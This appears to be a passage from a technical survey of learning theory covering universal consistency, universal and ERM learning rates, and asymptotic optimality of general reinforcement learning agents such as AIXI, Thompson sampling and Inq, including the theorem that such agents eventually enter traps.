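A learner can approach the best possible performance even without a concept class. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve, which is above zero when the same point can come with either label. A learner is universally consistent if its expected error rate tends to the Bayes error for every distribution as the number of examples grows. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that such learners exist. One is the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new point the majority label among the k closest examples, if k grows without bound but more slowly than the number of examples.

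The rule fails if k stays fixed. Suppose that each label is 1 with probability 90%, whatever the point. The best classifier always predicts 1 and errs 10% of the time. With k = 1, the learner copies a single neighbour's label and errs whenever that label differs from the true one, which happens 18% of the time however much data the learner has. Devroye's 1981 paper *On the Asymptotic Probability of Error in Nonparametric Discrimination* proved that for any fixed k the error rate converges for every distribution. It also bounded the limit, which is at most 73% higher than the Bayes error for k = 5 and at most 4% higher for k = 101.

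Stone's result holds for ordinary numerical data. *Universal Bayes consistency* (Hanneke, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2019) extends it to metric spaces, which are sets with a distance defined between every two points. The k-nearest-neighbour rule is not consistent in all of these spaces, but the paper gives a modified nearest-neighbour rule that is consistent in every metric space where some learner is.

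Universal consistency is a pointwise guarantee, and no learner can also guarantee a single rate of convergence across all distributions. *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error* (Devroye, 1982) shows that for any learner and any sequence of positive numbers that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution for which the learner's error rate exceeds the Bayes error by more than the n-th number in the sequence for infinitely many n.

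Such a distribution isn't hard to build. Let the points be whole numbers, each with a label fixed beforehand by a coin toss.

1. Spread 40% of the probability evenly over a million points. After 1,000 examples the learner has seen at most 1,000 of them. It can only guess the labels of the rest, so its expected error rate is about 20% or more.
2. Spread another 20% over 10¹⁵ further points. Even after 10¹² examples, the learner has seen at most one in a thousand of these, and its expected error rate is still about 10%.
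3. Spread another 10% over 10³⁰ points, which keeps the expected error rate near 5% after 10²⁷ examples. Continue in the same way, halving the probability each time, and put the remaining 20% on a single point.

The delays can be arbitrarily long. These figures are averages over the coin tosses, but a further argument shows that for some fixed set of labels, the error rate is near or above these levels at infinitely many stages. Yet a learner that only memorises labels is consistent here, because it eventually sees every point.

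Devroye and Lugosi (1995) stress that the bad distribution in this theorem is the same for all n. The theorem therefore applies to the learning curve a user would see. Someone who knows only that a learner is universally consistent can conclude nothing about its error rate after a billion examples.

### The worst case

A limited concept class makes a rate possible. The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) again measures the richness of the class, here as the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. A threshold classifier gives a real number the label 1 if it is at least some threshold, and 0 otherwise. The class of all threshold classifiers has VC dimension 1, because none of them gives a smaller number the label 1 and a larger number the label 0. The class of classifiers that label an interval 1 and everything else 0 has VC dimension 2, because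 none of them can give three numbers in increasing order the labels 1, 0, 1.

In the realizable case, the best worst-case expected error rate after n examples is of the order of the VC dimension divided by n. If the VC dimension is infinite, there is no worst-case guarantee. For any n, one can choose 2n points that the class can label in every way, make them equally likely and set their labels by fair coin tosses. The learner sees at most half of the points and can only guess the labels of the rest, so its expected error rate is at least 25%.

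In 1998, Antos and Lugosi objected that the worst distribution may be different for each n, as Bousquet and colleagues later did too. A two-point example shows how this happens in classification. One point is common and the other is rare, with probability ε. The class contains two classifiers, which agree on the common point and disagree on the rare one. The learner has to guess the rare point's label until that point appears in the examples. If the guess is wrong, the expected error rate after n examples is ε(1 − ε)^n.

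| Probability of the rare point | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵⁹ |
| 0.01 | 0.0037 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.00037 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.000037 |

Each row is a learning curve that falls exponentially, but the largest entry in a column falls only tenfold when the amount of data grows tenfold. The maximum over all values of ε is close to 1/(e·n), as it was for the numbered environments earlier. Frequent points add little error because the learner soon sees them, and very rare points add little because they seldom come up.

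For some classes, though, the worst-case rate also applies to the learning curve for a single distribution. For every finite d, Antos and Lugosi constructed a class of VC dimension d where, for any learner, there is a fixed distribution on which its expected error rate exceeds a value just under d/(2n) for infinitely many sample sizes n.

### One formula, two waiting times

Bousquet and colleagues give a short argument that extends the two-point calculation to any finite concept class. Let |H| be the number of classifiers in the class, and let ε be the smallest nonzero error rate among them. A classifier with an error rate of at least ε labels n random examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. The probability that at least one imperfect classifier fits all n examples is therefore at most |H|(1 − ε)^n. So a learner that outputs any classifier that fits the data has zero error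 with probability at least 1 − |H|(1 − ε)^n.

Suppose the class has 1,000 classifiers and we want this bound to be 0.05. The learner needs about 990 examples if ε is 0.01, but about 99,000 if ε is 0.0001. It is given |H| but not ε, which depends on the distribution and may depend on points outside the sample, so it cannot calculate how many examples it needs.

The same formula also gives a PAC guarantee if we replace ε with a tolerance of 1% and count a classifier as bad only if its error rate is at least that high. After 990 examples, whatever the distribution, there is a 95% probability that every classifier that still fits the data has an error rate below 1%. The designer can compute this number of examples in advance, but not the number needed for zero error, because that depends on ε, which is unknown.

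### Three possible rates

Bousquet and colleagues asked which rates are possible if the constants may depend on the distribution. A concept class is learnable at the universal rate R if there is a single learner such that, for every realizable distribution, there are constants C and c for which the learner's expected error rate is at most C·R(cn) for all n. In the PAC version, the same C and c must work for every distribution.

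"A Theory of Universal Learning" proves that every class with at least three classifiers has one of three optimal rates: exponential (e^(−n)), linear (1/n) or arbitrarily slow. So no class has an optimal rate of, say, 1/n² or 1/√n. Universally consistent learners exist, so every class is learnable in the weak sense that some learner's error rate tends to zero for every realizable distribution.

Finite classes have exponential rates, and so do threshold classifiers on the whole numbers. One learner for these thresholds predicts 0 everywhere until it sees a 1, then places the threshold at the smallest number it has seen with the label 1. Let p be the probability of the smallest number that can appear with the label 1. Once this number has appeared, the classifier makes no errors, and the chance that it hasn't appeared in n examples is (1 − p)^n. No learner can do better than an exponential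 rate, because there is always an exponentially small chance that all n examples are the same uninformative point.

Threshold classifiers on the real line have a linear rate. The true threshold lies in the gap between the largest number labelled 0 and the smallest number labelled 1, and this gap always contains numbers the learner hasn't seen. If the numbers are uniform between 0 and 1 and the learner picks the middle of the gap, its expected error rate is about 1/(2n), or 0.05% after 1,000 examples.

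The class of all classifiers on the whole numbers has arbitrarily slow rates, by the construction with ever larger groups of points.

The boundary between the first two rates depends on whether the class has an infinite Littlestone tree. A Littlestone tree has a point at each node and two branches, for the labels 0 and 1, and every finite path must agree with some classifier in the class. The tree is infinite if every path goes on forever. Real-valued thresholds have an infinite tree that follows a binary search. The first point is 1/2, the next is 1/4 if the label is 1 or 3/4 if it is 0, and the search can continue forever. Whole-number thresholds have trees of any finite depth but no infinite tree, because once some number x has the label 1, only finitely many thresholds remain and the search must stop.

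If a class has an infinite Littlestone tree, one can place a distribution along a random path, with probability 1/2 on the first point, 1/4 on the second, and so on. After 1,000 examples, the learner has usually seen little beyond the tenth point. It can only guess the label of the next point, and the points beyond the tenth have a total probability of about 1/1,000. Bousquet and colleagues used this method to prove that for every learner there is a fixed distribution on which its expected error rate is at least 1/(32n) for infinitely many sample sizes n.

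If there is no infinite Littlestone tree, a learner can guarantee a finite number of mistakes even against an opponent who chooses the points, as long as it is given the correct label after each guess. As in the guarantees for language learning, the learner is eventually right, but this gives no rate by itself because the last mistake may come very late. Bousquet and colleagues turn this guarantee into an exponential rate in three steps.

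1. Divide part of the data into batches and train a separate copy of the learner on each batch.
2. Choose the smallest batch size at which fewer than a quarter of the copies make a mistake on held-out examples.
3. Let the copies vote. If each copy is perfect with a probability comfortably above one half, the chance that the majority is wrong falls exponentially with the number of batches.

The batch size that works depends on the distribution, so the learner has to estimate it. Bousquet and colleagues also proved the converse, so a class has an exponential rate exactly when some learner's probability of outputting a classifier with zero error tends to 1.

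The boundary between linear and arbitrarily slow rates depends on a larger structure, the VC-Littlestone (VCL) tree. The first node on each path has one point, the second has two, and so on, with a branch for every labelling of the points at a node. An infinite VCL tree provides ever larger groups of points whose labels the learner cannot infer from earlier groups, and the construction of arbitrarily slow rates needs such groups. Without an infinite VCL tree, the learner can eventually rule out at least one labelling of every group of some fixed size. From then on, the problem resembles one with finite VC dimension, and the error rate falls like 1/n.

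A class can have infinite VC dimension without having an infinite VCL tree, or even an infinite Littlestone tree. Suppose the points are divided into blocks, with k points in block k, and the class contains every classifier that assigns the label 1 only to points within a single block. The VC dimension is infinite, so there is no worst-case guarantee. But the first example labelled 1 identifies the block and leaves only finitely many classifiers, so the universal rate is exponential.

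This example also shows that an error rate can fall exponentially and still be high after many examples. Suppose all the examples come from one block, its points are equally likely, and coin tosses have fixed their labels. The expected error rate falls exponentially whether the block has 100 points or a million, but after 1,000 examples it is about 0.002% in the first case and almost 50% in the second.

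### Noisy labels

Real labels contain mistakes, and a concept class rarely includes a perfect classifier. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, extended the theory to all distributions and found four optimal rates for the excess error. Which rate applies depends on the same two trees.

| Concept class | Realizable case | Agnostic case |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
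| Infinite, with no infinite Littlestone tree | e^(−n) | e^(−o(n)), just slower than exponential |
| Infinite Littlestone tree, but no infinite VCL tree | 1/n | o(1/√n), just faster than 1/√n |
| Infinite VCL tree | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

With noise, finite classes keep their exponential rate, but the constants become much worse. A single mistake no longer rules out a classifier, so the learner has to compare error rates. Let ε now be the gap between the lowest error rate in the class and the next lowest. The classifier with the fewest mistakes on n examples fails to be one of the best with probability at most 2|H|e^(−ε²n/2). For 1,000 classifiers, lowering this bound to 0.05 takes about 212,000 examples if the gap is 0.01 and about 2.1 billion if it is 0.0001, compared with 990 and 99,000 without noise.

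An infinite class with no infinite Littlestone tree falls just short of an exponential rate. For any function r(n) that grows more slowly than n, such as n/log n, some learner achieves the rate e^(−r(n)), but no learner achieves an exponential rate for every distribution.

Hanneke and Moran's proof uses the fact that every infinite class has a sequence of labelled points such that, for each i, some classifier in the class agrees with the first i − 1 labels and disagrees with the i-th. Suppose the i-th point has probability 2^(−i) and noise flips each label with probability 10%. By chance, the noise may make the data look as if the i-th of these classifiers were correct, and this will mislead any learner that does well when that classifier really is correct. The probability of this falls exponentially in n, but more slowly for larger i, because only about 2 × 2^(−i) × n examples come from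 the i-th point or later ones. As n grows, later and later points dominate the error, and the learning curve becomes flatter than any exponential. A single distribution can therefore produce a slow curve when there is noise, whereas without noise the slow curve was an envelope of exponential curves from a whole family of distributions.

For classes in the third row, the learner may face labels that are almost as random as fair coin tosses. Telling a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from one that does so 49% of the time takes thousands of tosses, and halving the bias quadruples the number. In the agnostic case, the worst-case rate for a class with finite VC dimension is 1/√n. The universal rate is faster only because √n times the excess error tends to zero for each distribution, at no guaranteed speed. This is a small gain for threshold classifiers on the real line, but a large one for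 classes in this row with infinite VC dimension, which have no worst-case guarantee.

The near-exponential learner is impractical. Noisy labels would disrupt the batch procedure, so Hanneke and Moran's learner tries every possible labelling of each batch and uses held-out data to choose among the results. A batch of 30 points has more than a billion labellings. Alongside this, the learner trains a universally consistent rule for distributions where some classifier outside the concept class has lower error than every classifier inside it. On those distributions, the learner's excess error eventually becomes negative.

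### When fitting the data is not enough

Many practical methods use empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means looking for a classifier in the concept class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Worst-case theory strongly supports ERM, since every ERM method learns any class that has a worst-case guarantee, and in the realizable case its worst-case rate is within a logarithmic factor of the best.

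The choice of learner matters much more for universal rates. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) studies the realizable case and assumes that ERM chooses the worst of the classifiers that fit the data equally well. It shows that, for classes that ERM can learn, the rate is exponential, 1/n, log(n)/n or arbitrarily slow. Only finite classes have the exponential rate.

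ERM can do worse than the learner described earlier, for example with threshold classifiers on the whole numbers. Suppose every label is 0 and the number k has probability 2^(−k). The earlier learner predicts 0 everywhere and is right from the start. But "always 0" is not a threshold classifier, so ERM must place a threshold above the largest number seen. If it chooses the next number, its expected error rate is about 0.72/n.

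The logarithm appears in the class of singletons, where each classifier gives one whole number the label 1 and all others the label 0. Suppose again that every label is 0, and that 1,000 numbers are equally likely. ERM has to pick a number that isn't in its examples and label it 1. It takes about 7,500 examples on average for all 1,000 numbers to appear, and until then ERM may pick one of the missing numbers, with an error rate of 1/1,000. This is close to log(n)/n, which is 0.0012 for n = 7,500. A learner that predicts 0 until a label of 1 appears in its examples would again make no mistakes.

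In a second paper, *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, Hanneke and Xu (2025) found only three rates for ERM in the agnostic case: exponential for finite classes, o(1/√n) for infinite classes with finite VC dimension, and arbitrarily slow at best for classes with infinite VC dimension. The table compares these rates with the optimal ones.

| Concept class | VC dimension | Best learner, realizable | ERM, realizable | Best learner, agnostic | ERM, agnostic |
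|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1,000 classifiers | At most 9 | e^(−n) | e^(−n) | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Thresholds on whole numbers | 1 | e^(−n) | 1/n | e^(−o(n)) | o(1/√n) |
| Singletons on whole numbers | 1 | e^(−n) | log(n)/n | e^(−o(n)) | o(1/√n) |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1 | 1/n | 1/n | o(1/√n) | o(1/√n) |
| Subsets of a single block | Infinite | e^(−n) | Arbitrarily slow at best | e^(−o(n)) | Arbitrarily slow at best |
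| All classifiers on whole numbers | Infinite | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

The ERM columns describe the worst way of choosing among classifiers that fit the data equally well. They show that fitting the data does not by itself guarantee the best rate. A particular training method may choose better, so these results do not show that it learns slowly.

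### What the constants hide

Letting the constants depend on the distribution reveals differences that a worst-case bound does not show. The three classes with VC dimension 1 in the table have the same worst-case rate in the realizable case, up to a constant, but whole-number thresholds and singletons allow far faster learning curves than thresholds on the real line. This matters when designing a learner, because in two of these three classes a method that merely fits the data can fail to achieve the faster rate.

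A universal rate, like any pointwise guarantee, isn't enough to determine how many examples to collect. Someone who collects 1,000 examples can't rule out the distribution that is worst for that sample size. A worst-case bound covers that distribution, but an exponential universal rate doesn't protect against it, because the block of a million points is consistent with such a rate.

The learner also cannot fully solve this problem by estimating the constants as it goes. The batch method estimates the batch size it needs, and this estimate is good with probability at least 1 − Ce^(−cn), but C and c again depend on the unknown distribution.

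Testing a classifier on fresh examples can bound its error rate with high confidence. By the finite-class formula with |H| = 1, a classifier with an error rate of 1% or more has less than a 5% chance of labelling all 300 of 300 fresh examples correctly. A perfect score on such a test is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, whatever the distribution and however the learner arrived at the classifier. The score doesn't show how many more training examples would bring the error rate down to 0.1%.

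## Agents that must learn any computable environment

An agent's actions affect its later observations and rewards, whereas a classifier receives the same training examples whatever it predicts. The agent can therefore miss something valuable by never trying it, or do damage that no later learning will undo. Both problems are worst when the class of possible environments contains every computable one.

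At each step, the agent takes one of finitely many actions and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Both may depend on the entire history, as long as some computer program could calculate them or their probabilities. Unlike a finite MDP, such an environment may have no state the agent can return to. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gives the example of a chatbot, whose conversation with a person never returns to the same point. Lattimore and Hutter chose computable environments because this class includes the real world if the laws of physics are computable.

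### Three definitions and a horizon

The agent gives the reward at step k a weight γₖ. Let Γₜ be the total weight from step t onward, γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …, which must be finite. The value of policy π in environment μ at step t, given the history so far, is

Vₜ(π, μ) = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …]

Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1. Without this step, every policy's value would tend to zero as the remaining weight ran out, so every policy would count as optimal in the limit.

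The gap Δ(t) is the highest value any policy could obtain from the same history, minus Vₜ(π, μ). On the histories that π itself produces, the three kinds of optimality introduced earlier are:

- **Strong asymptotic optimality:** Δ(t) → 0 with probability 1.
- **Weak asymptotic optimality:** (Δ(1) + … + Δ(n))/n → 0 with probability 1.
- **Asymptotic optimality in mean:** E[Δ(t)] → 0.

What an agent can achieve depends on how far ahead it looks. The effective horizon Hₜ(ε) is the smallest number of steps h for which Γₜ₊ₕ/Γₜ ≤ ε, so all but a fraction ε of the remaining weight falls within the next h steps. With geometric discounting and γ = 0.99, the horizon for ε = 1% is 459 steps at every time t. With the weights γₖ = 1/(k(k+1)), Γₜ is 1/t and the horizon for the same ε is 99t, so the agent looks 99,000 steps ahead at step 1,000 and 99 million at step one million.

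### The up/down proof

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal for all computable environments, under any computable discount. Their proof uses two actions, up and down. Here it is for γ = 0.99.

1. In the plain environment, up always pays 1/2 and down always pays 0, so the best possible value is 1/2.
2. The next 29 steps always carry just over a quarter of the remaining weight. An agent that plays down for 29 steps in a row therefore has a value below 3/8 when it starts, and a gap above 1/8. A strongly optimal agent can do this only finitely often.
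3. A deterministic agent has only one possible run in the plain environment. So there is a definite step T after which it never plays down 29 times in a row.
4. Now consider a second environment, which is the same except that after step T, the 29th down in a row pays 1, and so does every later down.
5. The agent never finds this out. It gets the same rewards in both environments and behaves the same way, so its value in the second is at most 1/2. A policy that played down from now on would get nothing for 28 steps and 1 at every step after that, for a value of about 0.755. The gap therefore stays above 1/4 forever.

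The agent must stop running long experiments to be optimal in the plain environment, but keep running them to be optimal in the second. It can never determine from its experience which of the two it is in.

### Computable policies and growing horizons

Weak optimality lets an agent experiment forever if the experiments take up a vanishing share of its time, but no computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal. Given such a policy, Lattimore and Hutter construct an environment that runs the policy's program and gives reward 0 for the action it chooses and 1 for any other. The environment is computable because the policy is, and the policy falls short of the optimum by 1 at every step. Cohen and colleagues (2019) note that a simple change extends the impossibility of strong optimality to computable policies that randomise. One way to do this is to give reward 1 only for the action the policy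 is less likely to take, which limits the policy to an average reward of about 1/2 per step.

This environment is about as complex as the policy itself, and Lattimore and Hutter doubt that the world is usually so adversarial. But they see a problem if the environment contains another learning agent, since each agent might need to become more complex than the other. They also note that computable policies can succeed in smaller classes, such as finite MDPs with deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

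A growing horizon creates a different obstacle, which extra computing power does not remove. Under the weights 1/(k(k+1)), half of the remaining weight at step t lies between steps t and 2t. Suppose the action up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 1/4, but playing down throughout some interval from t to 2t might unlock a reward of 1. If it does, always playing down has a value of at least 5/8, compared with 1/2 for always playing up. But to check, the agent has to play down for as long as it has already existed. If it does so infinitely often, its average gap does not tend to zero. If it eventually stops checking, there is an environment where the reward can be unlocked only after that point. Lattimore and Hutter concluded that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal under this discount.

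Lattimore and Hutter found a policy that is weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments under geometric discounting. The policy usually acts optimally for the first environment on a list that fits the history. At step n, it starts a burst of about log n random actions with probability 1/n. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, but on average they take up only about 100 of the first million steps.

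This policy may take a very long time to succeed. Suppose that 29 downs in a row would unlock a reward and that only the bursts lead the agent to try them. Producing such a run takes about a billion random actions, and the agent will typically not have taken that many before a step whose number has about 20,000 digits.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the best-known agent for this setting. It begins with a prior probability for every computable environment, higher for those with shorter programs, as in Solomonoff's theory of prediction. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and always chooses the action with the highest expected discounted reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes its optimality as maximising expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. This property is called Bayes-optimality. An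 agent that has it can still do badly forever in some environments, because only the average has to be the best possible.

Hutter conjectured in 2004 that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, showed that it is not and extended the result to any fixed prior. AIXI fails because it eventually stops exploring in some environments.

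*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates this with a Bayesian agent that considers far fewer environments. A safe action always pays 1/2. A risky action pays 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the risky action never paying, and probability 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each i ≥ 0. It discounts rewards geometrically with γ = 0.9.

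At step 0 there is a 1/4 chance that the risky action already yields a reward. Trying it once is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45, or 0.5875, which is more than the 0.5 from always playing safe, so the agent explores at first. But if the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that this action will ever yield a reward drops to 1/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 1/103 + (102/103) × 0.45, or about 0.455, so the agent will never try again. If the risky action starts yielding a reward at step 1,000, the agent will keep receiving 1/2 when it could have had 1. By the same calculation, a failed attempt at any step from 9 onward permanently ends its exploration.

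The agent has made no error by its own standard, since it gives up a large reward only in environments to which its prior assigns very low probability. The result therefore depends heavily on the prior. Leike and colleagues cite a proof that a bad enough prior can make a Bayesian agent follow any policy that earns some reward, however poor. For example, the prior can put nearly all its weight on environments where any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever. The agent then never departs from the policy, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the prior.

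AIXI does have a guarantee for more manageable classes of environments. Hutter proved in 2002 that if some policy's gap tends to zero on every history, in every environment of a class, then so does the gap of a Bayesian agent with a prior on that class. No such policy exists for the class of all computable environments.

### Thompson sampling

The usual remedy is to make a Bayesian agent explore more than it calculates to be optimal, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes. One way to do this is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts optimally for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again.

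In the example above, after the failure at step 100, the probability that the risky action has since started to give reward rises towards 1/103. Each draw then has nearly a 1% chance of picking such an environment, so the agent almost surely tries again. After another failure, the chance is smaller but still positive, so the agent explores more and more rarely but never stops.

Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment. The result does not require the discount to have a bounded horizon, so it also covers the weights 1/(k(k+1)), for which no deterministic policy can be even weakly optimal. An agent can start experiments that last as long as its entire past with a probability that shrinks to zero, so at any given late step it is probably not in the middle of one. But such experiments can still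 happen infinitely often, and each takes up a large share of all the steps so far, as with the learner whose errors came in ever longer blocks.

They also showed that Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. In their example, the agent can earn 1/2 per step by staying put or make a two-step detour that might lead to something better. It has to try the detour infinitely often. Halfway through, turning back is best in the true environment, but the agent continues because it is committed to the environment it sampled. With γ = 0.9, turning back is worth 0.45 and continuing at most 0.405, so the agent falls short of the optimal value by at least 0.045 infinitely often.

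Cohen and colleagues (2019, 2020) describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but Leike and colleagues proved only optimality in mean, which does not imply weak optimality, and left weak optimality as an open question. Another agent, BayesExp, is known to be weakly optimal in stochastic computable environments if the horizon grows more slowly than t. It explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which gradually falls.

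### How randomised agents escape the 2011 theorem

The up/down proof fails for an agent that randomises. Step 3 needs a single T after which the agent never plays down 29 times in a row, but a randomising agent has many possible runs in the plain environment, and there may be no such T.

For example, suppose an agent plays down at step t with probability t^(−1/29), independently of its earlier choices, until it sees a reward of 1, and always plays down after that. The chance of 29 downs in a row starting at step t is about 1/t. These chances add up to infinity, so the agent almost surely discovers the hidden reward, whatever T is. In the plain environment, its probability of playing down tends to zero and its value tends to 1/2. The agent is therefore strongly optimal in the plain environment and in all the modified ones.

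Unlike Thompson sampling, this agent never commits to an experiment. Even after 28 downs in a row, it will probably play up next, so its value stays high. But it explores far too much in any realistic lifetime. In the plain environment, it still plays down 62% of the time at step one million, and the rate doesn't fall to 10% until step 10²⁹.

Cohen and colleagues (2019) used a similar idea for all computable environments. Their agent, Inq (for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), considers experiments of every length m and estimates how much it would learn from each, measured by the expected change in its probabilities over environments. At each step, it takes the next action of the most informative m-step experiment with a probability proportional to this estimate, up to a limit of 1/(m²(m+1)). Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action. It completes an experiment only if it chooses to continue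 at every step.

The proof that Inq is strongly optimal has four steps.

1. The prior has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount of information to gain in expectation.
2. If the probability of exploring by some m-step experiment exceeded a fixed ε infinitely often, the agent would complete such experiments with probability at least εᵐ each time. It would gain an infinite amount of information, which is impossible. So the probability of exploring tends to zero.
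3. The agent explores in proportion to what it expects to learn, so eventually no m-step experiment has much left to teach it. Its predictions about every m-step course of action therefore approach the truth.
4. With a bounded horizon, some fixed m covers nearly all of the remaining weight. Accurate predictions for m steps are then enough to choose nearly optimal actions.

Inq doesn't contradict the 2011 theorem because it randomises, and the theorem covers only deterministic policies. The theorem also applies to geometric discounting, which has a bounded horizon, so the bounded horizon doesn't explain the difference. The bounded horizon matters only in step 4, because a horizon that keeps growing may grow faster than the agent learns about the more distant future. Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent can be strongly optimal in that case, but they haven't proved it.

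Inq is not computable, and the proof gives no rate of convergence. At each step of a 29-step experiment, Inq chooses to continue the experiment with probability at most 1/25,230. If no other experiment called for the same actions, the chance of completing it on a given attempt would be at most about 2 × 10⁻¹²⁸. In simulations on small grids, a simplified version of Inq that planned only six steps ahead did about as well as BayesExp, and better than Thompson sampling on the larger grid.

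### An agent that predicts only its own rewards

All of these agents maintain models of their environment, whereas many practical reinforcement learning methods learn only how much reward to expect from each action. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) introduced AIQI, the first agent of this second kind with a guarantee for general environments. AIQI predicts the total reward that will follow each action if it continues to behave as it does. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small fixed probability it acts at random.

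Kim and Lee prove that, with probability 1, AIQI's gap is eventually at most ε, for any ε chosen in advance. Fixed exploration makes this possible because an agent that never stops occasionally acting at random will eventually try every finite sequence of actions. This exploration also prevents the gap from shrinking to zero. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, their theorem allows the agent to act at random on at most one step in 10,000, and the agent predicts rewards 917 steps ahead.

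The proof assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent's set of possible predictors includes the correct one. This is hard to satisfy because the rewards depend on the agent's own future behaviour, which depends on its predictors. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that consult it. They also repair an earlier proof for Self-AIXI, an agent that learns a model of itself as well as of its environment, by adding random exploration.

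| Agent | Guarantee | Environments | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's policy | Weak | Deterministic computable | Geometric discounting |
| BayesExp | Weak | Computable | Horizon grows more slowly than t |
| Thompson sampling | In mean | Any countable class | True environment is in the class |
| Inq | Strong | Computable | Bounded horizon |
| AIQI | Gap eventually at most ε, with probability 1 | Those that meet the condition | Grain of truth |
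| AIXI | Best average under its prior; none of the above in general | Computable | None |

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to more general utility functions, and remarks that convergence guarantees are hard to prove for agents that can't rely on simplifying assumptions such as the Markov property.

### Traps

These definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its present position, so an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal. Cohen and colleagues (2019) point out that even an agent that destroys itself at the first step would qualify. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because any of them might contain a hidden treasure.

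Cohen and colleagues (2020) turned this remark into a theorem. It has four premises.

1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.
2. The true environment is computable.
3. The true environment contains no "heaven", which means that the agent's value does not approach 1, the maximum. High rewards may occur infinitely often, but the agent must not get close to the maximum for nearly all of its horizon.
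4. Some event, such as the agent's destruction, stays accessible. This means that a situation a program could recognise occurs infinitely often, and that from this situation some computable sequence of responses, lasting a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability.

The event therefore happens with probability 1. Cohen and colleagues omit the fourth premise and conclude that any event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

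The main step in the proof is a lemma that, from any recognisable situation that occurs infinitely often, such an agent follows every computable course of action lasting m steps infinitely often. Suppose instead that it follows one such course from one such situation only five times. An environment identical to the true one, except that a sixth attempt brings maximal rewards forever, is also computable. The agent never makes the sixth attempt, so it cannot distinguish the two environments. In the second environment, it could repeatedly achieve a value of 1, but its actual value stays lower because of the third premise. The gap between these values does not tend to zero, which contradicts the first premise. The agent must therefore make a sixth attempt, and by the same argument a seventh, and so on.

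If each attempt at a dangerous course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most about 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000. One author recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from a great height would make it possible to fly, which an asymptotically optimal agent would have to test.

The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because it requires the dangerous situation to recur in a positive fraction of all steps. The event then either happens or stops being accessible that often.

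The third premise matters less than it may seem because, according to Cohen and colleagues, all the existing asymptotically optimal agents they review try everything even where a heaven is within reach. Their word "incapacitated", for an agent that can no longer be destroyed, is more open to question. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer destroy itself, and they accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program. But operators can also make an event inaccessible by putting a fence around the cliff, which may take away very little of the agent's ability.

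The theorem also has the same weakness as the guarantee it is used to criticise, because it gives no time bound. An agent that explores like Inq might take far longer than any machine will last to complete a dangerous sequence of 29 actions, but if a single wrong action is enough to cause harm, the harm could come early.

### Assuming that the agent can recover

One response is to assume that every mistake can be repaired. With a suitable discount, optimality in mean then implies sublinear regret, as explained earlier. More exactly, Leike and colleagues assume that if an agent follows even the worst policy until step t and then switches to the best one, the value it loses tends to zero as t grows.

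The recoverability assumption is hard to satisfy with a fixed horizon. If recovering from a mistake always takes 50 steps, an agent with geometric discounting loses about the same amount of value however late the mistake occurs, so the environment would have to allow faster and faster recovery. With a growing horizon, a delay of 50 steps matters less and less. Leike and colleagues suggest the weights e^(−√t)/√t, under which the horizon for ε = 1% is about 940 steps at step 10,000 and about 9,200 at step one million. Thompson sampling is compatible with these weights, but the proof that Inq is strongly optimal requires a bounded horizon, so strong optimality is unproved for the discounts that make recoverability plausible.

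Cohen and colleagues (2020) object that algorithms designed for recoverable environments may fail catastrophically in real ones, because assuming recoverability rules out catastrophe. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes a similar point about methods that learn over many episodes and start afresh after each disaster. This is acceptable in a simulator, but if the simulator misses important details, it is not acceptable in surgery or when flying an expensive spacecraft.

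### Asking for help

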